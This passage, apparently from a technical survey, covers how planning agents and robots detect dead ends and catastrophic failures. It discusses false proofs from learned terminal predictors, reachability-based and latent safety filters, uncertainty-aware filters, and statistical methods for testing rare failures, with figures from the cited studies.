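If the predictor misses an ending, the program loses a proof. The search continues past the end, as Guei and colleagues observed in Gomoku, and keeps averaging. A false alarm is worse because it creates a false proof. In an average over 1,000 visits, one result of −1 that should have been +1 changes the value by 0.002. Under the proof rules, the same error can decide the value of the position before it. The search also stops visiting proven positions, so further simulations can't correct the mistake.

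If the predictor wrongly reports an ending in 1% of unfinished positions, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false proof among 100 such positions is 63%. With the 800 simulations per move that MuZero used in board games, the chance is 99.97%.

Whether a false proof affects the decision depends on whose move it is. Suppose each player always has ten moves, and the predictor wrongly labels 1% of positions as won for the program. For one of the program's moves to look like a forced win, the predictor has to mislabel all ten of the opponent's replies as wins for the program. The probability of that is $0.01^{10}$, or $10^{-20}$.

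The opponent's replies give no such protection against false losses. If the predictor also wrongly declares 1% of positions won for the opponent, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one of the ten replies makes a sound move look lost. The program would regularly reject good moves, although it would almost never reject all ten. The search also doesn't check the opponent's replies when the predictor wrongly declares a win immediately after the program's own move. With ten moves, there is a 9.6% chance of at least one such error, and the program would then stop searching and play that move.

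The protection is weakest in forced lines. If the opponent has only one legal reply, one error is enough to defeat it. Proof-number search would probably increase this risk, because it prioritizes positions where the opponent has few replies and counts a false win as a finished part of the proof.

An agent acting alone has no opponent whose replies could expose a false success. Cazenave and Saffidine note that the same player chooses at every position of a one-player puzzle. If the agent's actions have predictable results, one successful plan proves success, so a single false report of reaching the goal, at any depth in the tree, produces a false proof at the root. With 100 checked positions, the chance of a false proof is again 63%. False crashes do less damage because the search declares a dead end only when every action looks fatal. Random outcomes can protect against false successes as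 an opponent does, because a proof then has to cover every possible result of an action.

### Errors that occur together

The figure of $10^{-20}$ assumes independent errors. But ten replies to the same move lead to ten very similar positions, and a predictor is likely to treat them alike, as KataGo's value network did with ring-shaped groups.

Suppose that in 1% of positions the predictor raises a false alarm after 90% of the replies, and that its error rate elsewhere is 0.1%. The overall rate is still about 1%, but the chance of being wrong about all ten replies is now $0.01 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about one in 290.

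As with the shortcuts, correlation concentrates the errors in fewer searches, so false proofs become less common. But when one does occur, the opponent's replies offer little protection against it.

No published study appears to combine proof rules with a learned terminal test, so all these figures are calculations. In the closest experiment, from *On some improvements to Unbounded Minimax*, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2025) tested a minimax search that always extends the most promising line. They measured its average score against an unmodified version over 22 games, from −100 for losing every game to +100 for winning every game.

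Removing the rule that prefers proven wins and avoids proven losses reduced the score to −5. When the researchers also replaced the exact results of finished games with a learned evaluation, the score fell to −13. The effect was negligible in Hex, but in xiangqi (Chinese chess) the score fell from −11 to −89. They didn't test the learned evaluation with the rule switched on, a combination that could produce false proofs.

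### Possible repairs

A program could accept a predicted ending as proof only when the predictor is very confident. In the earlier example of a useful predictor, only 47% of the reported endings were real. Suppose a stricter threshold finds half of the endings instead of 90%, but reduces false alarms from 0.1% to 0.001% of other steps. Then 98% of reported endings are real, and the chance of a false proof among 800 positions is about 0.8%. This works only if very confident predictions are also very accurate, including on imagined states. That isn't guaranteed, since KataGo was over 99% confident in many of the positions it went on to lose.

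Winands and colleagues used a threshold more cautiously, only to end playouts early. When their program's evaluation function gave one side a lead of at least 1,000 points, the program stopped the playout and scored it as a win for that side. The score went only into the averages, and a proof still required a finished game inside the tree. A learned predictor could be used the same way, which would avoid false proofs but also give up the benefit of proofs.

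Soft proofs are a compromise in which the search passes probabilities up the tree instead of proven results. Product propagation, which resembles Pearl's product rule, multiplies the chances of winning after each of the opponent's replies. If the estimated chance of winning is 90% after each of ten replies, the move gets a value of $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Kowalski and colleagues noted in 2023 that the method had outperformed proof-number search in some games, all with exact rules, and they planned to combine it with their own work.

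For an agent acting alone, the product rule gives the chance that at least one plan succeeds. If each of 100 plans independently has a 1% chance of reaching the goal, the rule gives 63%. But the agent can carry out only one plan, which still has a 1% chance. Using the highest value instead of the product would avoid this overestimate, though it would still favour the plan with the largest error.

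A search can also count every doubtful ending against whatever it is trying to prove. Cazenave did this in Go, where random games can go on almost indefinitely. He cut games off at a fixed length and, when searching for a win, counted the unfinished ones as losses, so no win could depend on the cutoff. Similarly, a proof that a plan is safe could count every doubtful crash as real, while a proof that a crash is unavoidable could ignore the doubtful ones. The predictor would still have to recognise which endings are doubtful.

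If an exact simulator exists but is too slow for the whole search, the program could use it to check only the lines that make up a proof. This takes the least computation for an agent acting alone in a predictable environment. A 20-step plan takes 20 simulated steps, which would also reveal any crash that the predictor missed. In a game, the simulator has to check every defence, which means 27,000 checkmates for the level-7 trap described above. The program also can't recover a good move that the search discarded because of a false loss unless it checks the losses too. Many robots have no simulator accurate enough for these checks.

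A program can also check the detector's rules instead of each alarm. *SixthSense* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2010) learns rules for recognising dead ends in planning problems, and the rules are sound, meaning that every state they identify is a dead end. One or two dozen rules could cover millions of dead ends, and using them let some planners solve problems that they couldn't handle before. But these problems came with a complete written description of what each action does, and a world model trained on camera images has no such description to check a rule against.

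## Can an agent learn to recognise states from which disaster is unavoidable?

An agent can learn to recognise some dead ends well before the failure is visible, if the detector receives the information needed to identify them. SixthSense relied on a written description of every action. A detector that learns from recorded failures doesn't need one, so it can work with camera images and learned models, but it will miss some dead ends and raise some false alarms.

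Researchers usually train the detector separately from the value function because a value function adds up rewards, so enough small gains can outweigh a failure. A plan with 50 rewards of +1 and one failure of −10 totals +40, while a safe plan with 35 rewards of +1 totals +35, so a planner that maximises the total will choose the plan that fails. If it scored each plan by its lowest reward instead, it would compare −10 with +1 and choose the safe plan.

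A larger penalty would reverse this choice, but it has to exceed the most the agent could gain by accepting the failure, and the designer may not know that amount in advance. It also makes the agent overreact to errors in the model. If the penalty for failure is 1,000 points, a false 2% chance of failure lowers a plan's estimated value by 20 points, and the planner will give up as much as 20 points of reward to avoid it.

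### The worst moment still to come

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, scores a state by the worst moment the agent will face even if it acts optimally from then on. It starts from a margin $\ell(s)$, which is negative if the state $s$ is a failure and positive otherwise. For a robot near a staircase, the margin could be the distance to the edge.

The safety of a sequence of states is its smallest margin, $\min(\ell(s_0), \ell(s_1), \ell(s_2), \dots)$. This equals the smaller of $\ell(s_0)$ and the smallest margin in the rest of the sequence. The agent can't change its present margin, but it can choose the action with the safest continuation. The safety value of a state is therefore

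$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\right\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. If the value is negative, the state is either a failure already or a dead end. Later gains can't raise the value above the present margin. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version for two sides, in which a disturbance such as a gust of wind always works against the agent.

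Suppose a trolley stands near a staircase. It can brake while it rolls slowly, but not once it rolls fast.

| State | Margin | Possible next states | Safety value | Discounted value, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Parked | 3 | Parked, rolling slowly | 3 | 3 |
| Rolling slowly | 2 | Parked, rolling fast | 2 | 2 |
| Rolling fast | 1 | Over the edge | −1 | −0.8 |
| Over the edge | −1 | Over the edge | −1 | −1 |

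The fast-rolling trolley hasn't reached the edge and its margin is still positive, but its safety value is already −1. A detector that used only the margin would raise the alarm one step later, when the trolley has fallen.

An agent can't reliably learn these values from the equation above, because the equation has more than one solution. If the agent starts with an estimate of −1 for both the parked and the slowly rolling trolley, each estimate keeps the other at −1. The parked trolley's best next state has a value of −1, so its own value stays at −1, and further training never removes the false alarm.

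Fisac and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with a discount:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\right\}.$$

Every update now mixes in some of the present margin. The parked trolley's false −1 rises to 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6 after one update and eventually reaches 3. Each round of updates multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of estimates by at most $\gamma$, so they all converge to the same solution. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this guarantees that temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate towards the estimate for the next state, finds it. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues and notes that the solution approaches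 the undiscounted one as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

The discount makes doomed states harder to detect when the failure is many steps away. If every doomed state has a margin of 1 and the failure has a margin of −1, a state $k$ steps before the failure has a value of $1 - 2\gamma^k$. This value is negative only for the last six steps before the failure when $\gamma = 0.9$, and for the last 68 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Raising the alarm threshold above zero gives earlier warnings, but also more false alarms in safe states with a small margin.

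### Dead ends as probabilities

Reachability needs a margin and usually treats a state as either safe or doomed. When actions have random results, the probability of failure can be more useful. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi et al., 2019) uses a separate reward of −1 for failure and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. The resulting value $Q_D(s,a)$ is the negative of the probability that the episode ends in failure after action $a$, even if the agent does its best to avoid failure from then on. An action that is certain to lead to a dead end has a value of −1.

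A discount would distort these probabilities. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a certain failure 100 steps away would have a value of −0.37, the same as a 37% risk of immediate failure. The method can omit the discount because it assumes that every episode eventually ends.

The agent then limits how often it chooses each action:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing $a$ in state $s$. If an action leads to a dead end 80% of the time, $Q_D$ is at most −0.8, so the agent may choose the action at most 20% of the time. It never needs a list of the dead ends themselves.

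This cap reduces wasted attempts while an agent explores, but it is too weak to protect a robot that must not fail even once. It lets the agent choose an action with a 50% risk half the time, which is a 25% risk per decision. After ten such decisions, the probability that the agent has reached a dead end is 94%.

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), Fatemi and colleagues applied the idea to records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. One network estimated the risk of death and another, trained with a reward of +1 for recovery, estimated the chance of survival. They looked for patient conditions with a high estimated risk of death and a low estimated chance of survival, and for treatments that seemed to lead to them. Researchers can't confirm from the records that a patient in such a condition was beyond help, because each patient received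 only one course of treatment and a different one might have worked.

Classical planners have other sound tests for dead ends besides SixthSense's rules. One standard test ignores everything that an action uses up or destroys, so any fact that becomes true stays true. If the planner can't reach the goal even in this easier problem, the state is a dead end. For example, if the goal requires an intact cup, the test flags any state where the cup is already broken and no action can repair it. The test never raises a false alarm, but it misses some dead ends, such as a robot with too little charge to get home, because it ignores battery use.

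### Filters that look one step ahead

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) combines reachability with world models to prevent failures that are hard to express as a distance, such as a spill. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns a safety margin from the corresponding latent states. The researchers then train a safety value function and a fallback policy entirely inside the world model, so the robot causes no new spills while it learns.

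When the robot is running, the latent safety filter predicts the state that each proposed action would lead to. If that state's safety value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. The filter doesn't depend on where the action came from, so the same filter can check a person's remote commands and a trained policy's actions.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that has to steer around an obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Measured against the exact solution, the filter missed 1.4% of the unsafe states and raised a false alarm in 2.7% of the safe ones. A version that received the car's true position instead of images missed 5% and raised false alarms in 1%. The image-based fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where a perfect driver could avoid it.

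Gaps in the training data led to false alarms. When the world model was trained only on data of the car driving straight or turning left, the filter flagged states from which the car could escape only by turning right.

The next task was to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not recognise the fallen blocks until step 28. The researchers also used this task to compare the safety value with SQRL's safety critic, a learned function that estimates the chance of later failure. The critic learns a discounted version of the failure probability used in dead-end discovery. Both detectors used the same world model and protected the same policy, which the researchers had trained with DreamerV3 and a penalty for fallen blocks.

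| Controller | A red block fell | Lifted the block safely | Unfinished |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dreamer policy alone | 36% | 64% | 0% |
| With safety critic, risk limit 0.1 | 28% | 68% | 4% |
| With safety critic, risk limit 0.05 | 22% | 8% | 70% |
| With latent safety filter | 20% | 80% | 0% |

Each row covers 50 runs, so the filter prevented only one more failure than the stricter critic. The two differ clearly in how many tasks they finished. Halving the critic's risk limit prevented three more failures but left 70% of runs unfinished. With the filter, 10 of 50 runs still failed, so it was far less accurate than it was with the car.

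The researchers tested the filter on a real robot, using a policy that tended to lift an open bag of Skittles by the wrong end. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and in 3 of those 4 only one sweet fell out. A better policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did little harm when it wasn't needed. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills with M&M's bags, which are stiffer. With one of these bags, it intervened before the spill but the fallback policy couldn't stop it, so recognising the danger isn't enough if the model mispredicts whether the fallback will work.

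Later filters are more flexible. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user show the robot an image of what to avoid, and treats a predicted state as a failure if it is similar enough to the image. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) replaces the abrupt switch to the fallback policy with smoother corrections to the proposed action.

### Treating ignorance as a failure

A latent safety filter depends on the world model's predictions, which can be wrong in the very states that are dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives towards a hazard that was scarce in its world model's training data. The model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place, so the filter detects no danger.

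Their filter, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. It treats disagreement $u$ above a threshold $\epsilon$ as a failure in its own right by changing the margin to

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $z$ is the latent state and $\kappa$ a positive constant. The reachability backup then does the rest. If every action from a state leads either to a known failure or into unfamiliar territory, the filter flags that state in advance. Taking the lowest of several value estimates, as MRS.Q does, also penalises disagreement, but it doesn't produce a separate alarm.

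Seo and colleagues set the threshold with conformal calibration, which uses held-out examples to limit how often a new example of the same kind falls on the wrong side of it. Their examples are familiar trajectories, because nobody can collect a representative set of unfamiliar ones. The calibration therefore limits how often familiar situations raise false alarms, but gives no guarantee about how often unfamiliar ones go undetected.

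The filter's error rates depend heavily on the choice of threshold. In one test with the car, the calibrated filter missed about 5% of unsafe states and wrongly flagged 7% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut false alarms to 2% of safe states, but the filter then missed 57% of unsafe states.

In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling it, the latent safety filter reduced failures from 41% to 30%, and UNISafe reduced them to 20%. But UNISafe overrode the policy about 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the latent safety filter, and left 8% of attempts unfinished, compared with 1%. A variant that didn't distinguish gaps in the model's knowledge from ordinary randomness had slightly fewer failures, at 18%, but left 28% of attempts unfinished.

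Disagreement reveals only some of the model's errors. Like MRS.Q's value functions, the networks learn from the same data and can make the same mistake. Seo and colleagues note that predictions can be inaccurate even in familiar situations. Their networks are also separate from the world model they check, so they may be confident where the world model is uncertain.

A tree search can also track uncertainty. Epistemic MCTS, which Oren and colleagues published in 2025, extends AlphaZero and MuZero by passing an estimate of the learned model's uncertainty up the tree along with the value. They used it for exploration, giving uncertain branches a bonus because the program can learn the most there. It was much faster than the ordinary programs on tasks where rewards are rare.

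A cautious planner could subtract the uncertainty from a move's value instead of adding it. If one move is worth 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4 and another is worth 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.1 and 0.25, so the planner would choose the second. Epistemic MCTS was not designed to detect disasters, and its exploration results don't show how many such a planner would avoid. The estimate would also leave out the uncertainty of any reply the search has never visited.

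### A check just before contact

Some failures are easier to predict because they depend on a single event. *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) checks for failed grasps before a robot closes its gripper. Robot policies often output a short sequence of actions at once, so the system can detect a planned grasp in advance. Half a second before the gripper is due to close, a world model predicts the latent state half a second after it closes. A logistic regression then estimates the probability of failure from that predicted state, and the robot stops if the probability is above a threshold.

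The world model learns from unlabelled recordings, so people only have to label about 250 grasps per task. The whole check takes about 22 milliseconds. It predicts whether one particular action will fail, whereas a reachability filter tests whether the robot could still recover. The robot can still recover from most failed grasps.

Stopping the robot normally hides whether the alarm was right. Zheng and colleagues therefore had the robot pause for five seconds after each alarm and then carry on with the grasp. They ran 50 live trials per task:

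| Task | Failed grasps missed | Good grasps wrongly stopped |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cup | 3 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| Box | 0 of 22 | 7 of 28 |
| Pencil | 3 of 22 | 3 of 28 |
| Towel | 6 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

Across all tasks, ContactGuard missed 13% of failures and stopped 12% of good grasps. The balance between these errors differed by task because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each, from 0.02 for the box to 0.61 for the towel. A threshold as low as 0.02 suggests that the outputs can't be read as probabilities. With 22 real failures, even a perfect record on the box is compatible with a true miss rate of roughly one in eight.

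Two tests suggest that the prediction itself contributes to these results. In the first, the same kind of classifier did worse on all four tasks when it used the current latent state instead of the predicted one. For the cup, the chance that a failed grasp received a higher score than a successful one fell from 96% to 83%. The second test kept the camera images from successful attempts but replaced the planned actions with actions from failed ones. The estimated risk rose in at least 64% of cases on every task, so the check responds to the action as well as to the scene. On the hardest task, the risk fell or stayed the same in 36% of cases, although some of the borrowed actions may have suited the new scene.

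### Can a language-model agent tell what it can undo?

Language-model agents that operate websites and computers can also take irreversible steps, such as confirming a purchase or sending an email. Gu and colleagues, in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), point out that such steps rule out the usual tree-search method of trying an action and going back if it turns out badly. Their agent, WebDreamer, uses a language model to describe the likely result of each candidate action and scores these descriptions before acting.

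WebDreamer's scores measure progress on the task. To check whether an action is irreversible, the agent could also simulate undoing it and compare the result with the starting state. It could then ask a person to confirm any action that it can't simulate undoing.

The simulation may lack the facts that determine whether an action can be undone. A button labelled "Delete" might move a file to a recycle bin or erase it for good, and the page may not show which. An email program may offer to recall a message that the recipient has already read. Wrongly reporting that a step is reversible can cause permanent damage, while a false alarm only adds a confirmation step, so a test should count the two errors separately. Researchers could measure both by running the actions on a copy of the system, trying to undo them, and comparing the copy with a saved original.

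### What the latent state leaves out

Every detector that reads a latent state depends on what that state contains. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with a robot that had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before it overheated. The robot's safety filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it had both a colour camera and a thermal camera, but failed to in 17 when it had only the colour camera.

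The colour images show some signs of overheating, because wax visibly melts as it heats up. A simple classifier that read the encoded colour images identified overheating with 87% accuracy, but overheating was rare in the data. With safe and unsafe cases weighted equally, its accuracy was 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The thermal images gave 98% on the same measure.

The colour-only filter often intervened, but its fallback policy then left the pan on the hotplate. The model had not learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating. In 15% of its test predictions, it wrongly predicted that a safe sequence of actions would end in overheating, compared with 0.4% for the model with both cameras. If the model predicts that every action will end badly, the fallback policy cannot identify the one that works.

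Kim and colleagues improved this by training the model to predict thermal images from colour images. The robot then lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the colour camera. The extra training taught the model what lifting does, but the robot still couldn't measure the temperature with a colour camera, so it intervened earlier than necessary and at less consistent temperatures.

In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill clearly, but not whether one is coming. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper did so only once.

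The researchers then lowered each model's alarm threshold to a level expected to miss about 12% of spills. With a full bottle, both models let the robot pour in 7 of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the model with the touch sensor allowed it in 60% of trials and the camera-only model in 18%. Lowering the threshold can reduce misses even when a model lacks information such as touch, but only by also blocking most safe actions.

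An encoder can also discard information that the camera recorded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves that if an encoder gives two states the same latent value, any detector that receives only that value and the proposed action must give the same output for both. If the action is safe in one state and dangerous in the other, the detector is wrong about one of them, and training it further can't fix this.

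They tested how often this happens in a simulated maze where a ball has to avoid the walls and a block. They created 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same push is dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The block is plainly visible in the images, but the world model had learned to predict its own next latent state, and its encoder had evidently left the block out of that state. The filter built on this latent state gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. It rejected the push in 484 pairs and allowed it in the other 116.

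The researchers compared this filter with two alternatives. One added the safety labels to the world model's training, and the other used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They calibrated all three to miss about 2% of dangerous actions.

| Source of the filter's latent state | Dangerous actions missed | Missed when the block was the danger | Safe actions refused | Scene pairs told apart |
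|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 0% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 10% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 86% |

All three filters met the overall target, although the first couldn't detect the block at all. Most dangers came from the walls, and the first filter could infer these dangers from the ball's position and speed, so missing those from the block hardly affected its average. A calibrated miss rate can therefore hide a failure to detect one kind of danger, just as a high average accuracy can.

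Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals but touched a wall or the block in 48% of all episodes. With the separate encoder, it still reached 72% of the goals, and episodes with contact fell to 7%. The other two filters cut contact to 4% of episodes or less, but the planner reached only 39% and 32% of the goals. Mootz and colleagues used one maze and one world model, so the separate encoder's advantage may not carry over to other settings. The encoder can also recover only what the camera recorded, so it would not have helped with the opaque bottle.

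A planner can miss a danger even when the latent state encodes it. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a world model whose latent states encoded an agent's position almost perfectly. The agent still reached only 7% of distant goals, because position accounted for less than 1% of the latent distance that the planner used as its score. A new score trained on the same latent states raised this to 96.7%. The task was to reach goals rather than avoid disasters, but a disaster detector can fail in the same way. If the latent state contains information about the danger but the detector gives it too little weight, retraining the detector can help. If the encoder has dropped that information, the detector needs another encoder, and if the sensors never recorded it, the robot needs another sensor.

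The calibration in the maze also assumes that new dangerous actions resemble the random ones used to set the threshold. Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to a planner's own proposals as future work. In their experiment, the planner proposed one plan at a time without access to the filter's decisions. A planner that used the filter inside its search would tend to select dangerous actions that the filter wrongly accepts, just as the planner in the earlier shortcut example tended to pick a crash that its model had missed.

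## How can a catastrophe be found that the agent has hardly ever, or never, experienced?

Developers can find some catastrophes that an agent has never experienced if they search, usually in a simulator, for situations in which it would fail. Learned dead-end detectors don't replace this search, because they need examples of failure to learn from. But if the simulator leaves out the danger and nothing the agent has observed points to it, the agent needs help from someone who already knows about it.

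### What a clean test record shows

Suppose an agent completes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that still gives a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Bounding the rate at 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure among them raises the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000.

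*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a carmaker that believes the harm of one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, so the car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles. By the formula above, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 million miles without a crash.

Simulated trials are easier to run, but finding a failure can still take too many of them. In the same study, a typical simulated humanoid robot trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 10,000 random episodes would miss this failure 91% of the time. Detecting it with 95% probability would take about 330,000 episodes, more than were used in training.

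The bound also applies only to the kinds of situation that occurred in the trials. KataGo's ring weakness went unnoticed through years of ordinary games because those games almost never reached a position that exposed it. If the developers retrain the agent, the old trials don't count as trials of the new agent.

### Testing dangerous situations more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur, then correcting the estimate for this. Suppose 1% of a car's journeys are on ice, where it crashes once in 100 journeys, and it never crashes elsewhere. Its overall crash rate is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 random tests will usually contain no crash.

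If half of the 1,000 tests are on ice, about five will end in a crash. Icy journeys are 50 times as common in the tests as in reality, so each crash counts as 1/50, or 0.02, of a crash. The estimated crash rate is (5 × 0.02)/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is the correct rate. Random testing would need about 50 times as many journeys for the same precision.

In general, if $p(x)$ is how often situation $x$ occurs in reality and $q(x)$ how often it occurs in the tests, the estimate is

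$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if test $i$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise. Uesato and colleagues show that the most precise estimate comes from multiplying each situation's natural frequency by the square root of its failure probability. A situation 100 times as dangerous as another should therefore get 10 times as much extra testing.

The method works badly if the tester has overlooked a danger. Suppose the car also crashes whenever a tree lies across the road, which happens on 1 in 10,000 journeys, none of them icy. The true crash rate is now 2 in 10,000. There is a 95% chance that none of the 500 tests without ice includes a fallen tree, and the estimate then misses half the risk. If one test does include a fallen tree, that crash counts almost double and the estimate jumps to about 21 in 10,000.

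### Learning from weaker agents where to look

Testers rarely know which situations are dangerous. A network could learn to predict them from recorded failures, but a well-trained agent fails too rarely to provide many. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained their predictor on failures from earlier versions of the agent, which had failed much more often during training. Their predictor estimates the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training.

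To search for a failure, the program draws a batch of starting conditions at random, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. To estimate the failure rate, it uses importance sampling, with the predictions determining how often it tests each starting condition. The researchers tried both the search and the estimate on a simulated racing car that must not hit a wall and on the humanoid robot. The table shows how many episodes each method needed.

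| Aim | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Find one crash, car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one fall, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the crash rate, car | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the fall rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The first two rows give the median of five agents. In the last two, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The savings are smaller there because an accurate estimate has to cover every common way of failing, while a search can stop at the first failure.

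With the predictor, finding a fall took six minutes, or 76 minutes including the time to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours without it. The predictor also helped choose between agents. Among 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never fell during random testing, so it could not rank those 36. Testing with the predictor identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

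The method relies on the final agent failing in much the same situations as its predecessors. If a weakness appears only late in training, the predictor has no examples of it and may direct the tests elsewhere. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the number of tests needed to find a failure compared with random testing alone. Adding random tests protects against a bad predictor but finds new kinds of failure no faster than random testing does.

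Their predictor chooses only how an episode starts. Adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues applied to autonomous vehicles in 2018, also controls what happens during it. At every step, a second program chooses disturbances such as a pedestrian's movement or an error in a sensor reading. It earns a reward for causing a failure and loses some for each unlikely disturbance. It therefore earns more reward for a crash that takes three disturbances with a probability of 1 in 10 each (1 in 1,000 together) than for one that takes a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 10,000. This method finds a likely path to failure but doesn't estimate the overall failure rate, since many other paths may lead to a crash.

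### Searching for a learned model's worst predictions

These methods test the whole agent. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents BASIN-LENS, which instead searches for situations where a learned model predicts badly. It uses only starting conditions that the environment allows, so it can't produce a failure by distorting the camera image or placing objects in impossible positions.

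The main experiment uses the block-pushing task Push-T. The researchers drew up a grid of 12,016 valid starting conditions, each a combination of positions for the agent, the block and the goal. To test one, they run the task eight times in the simulator, have the model predict each run, and average the four largest errors. A search may test at most 16, 32 or 64 starting conditions.

BASIN-LENS draws candidates for the next combination from two sources. A statistical model of the results so far suggests combinations anywhere on the grid where the error is likely to be high or is still very uncertain. The method also changes one coordinate at a time in the worst combinations found so far. It then tests the most promising candidate from both sources. The table shows how often each method found an error of at least 1.60, a threshold the researchers had set in advance, in its 64 runs. The middle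 column gives results for the statistical model alone.

| Combinations tested | Random search | Statistical model alone | BASIN-LENS |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 1.6% | 9.4% | 6.2% |
| 32 | 4.7% | 23.4% | 20.3% |
| 64 | 10.9% | 40.6% | 54.7% |

The success rate of random search suggests that only about 20 of the 12,016 combinations exceed the threshold. BASIN-LENS found one in more than half of its runs while testing 0.5% of the grid. Its lead over the statistical model alone could be due to chance, and it was slightly behind when both tested fewer combinations. In tests on Atari games, random search or the statistical model did best. The evidence for targeted search in general is therefore stronger than the evidence for BASIN-LENS.

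A search for extreme results also picks up unlucky runs, so Shi and colleagues checked their findings in two ways. They first retested 24 selected combinations from a smaller grid on 16 new random seeds. The average error was 1.311, only about 11% above the 1.186 for the simulator's default start. Combinations selected by random search averaged 1.292, although the two sets weren't directly comparable. They then took the eight worst combinations on a third grid and tested all valid neighbours one step away on new seeds. The neighbours' average error was 1.252, compared with 0.608 around middling combinations and 0.546 around random ones. The neighbour test is better evidence that the model has whole regions of bad predictions, and a second set of runs showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

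Some of the errors concern events that matter to a planner. In a task with a wall, the search results included 92 starting conditions, out of 900 tested, in which the agent passed through an opening but the model predicted that it would stay on the same side. In a task with two rooms, changing only the agent's starting position raised the error in its predicted position from 13 to 89 pixels, because the model predicted that the agent would stop moving after a few steps.

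Shi and colleagues also tested whether the errors affect planning. They compared a planner that ranked plans with the learned model to one that used the real simulator. The planner with the simulator made 0.44 more progress on the task from the four starting conditions with the highest prediction error, 0.47 more from those with middling error, and 0.33 more from random ones. Using the learned model therefore hurt planning about as much in ordinary situations as in those the search had found.

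A search for missed catastrophes would need a different score, because pushing a block badly doesn't end the episode, and a model can get most of a scene wrong but still predict the decisive event correctly. A more direct score would count the cases in which a crash occurs in the simulator but the model predicts none.

### When the simulator makes the same mistake

BASIN-LENS treats the simulator's result as the truth. If neither the simulator nor the learned model includes the fact that wet tiles are slippery, both will predict that a robot can turn quickly on them, so the measured error is zero and the search moves on. A larger search budget doesn't help, because no starting condition makes the simulated robot slip.

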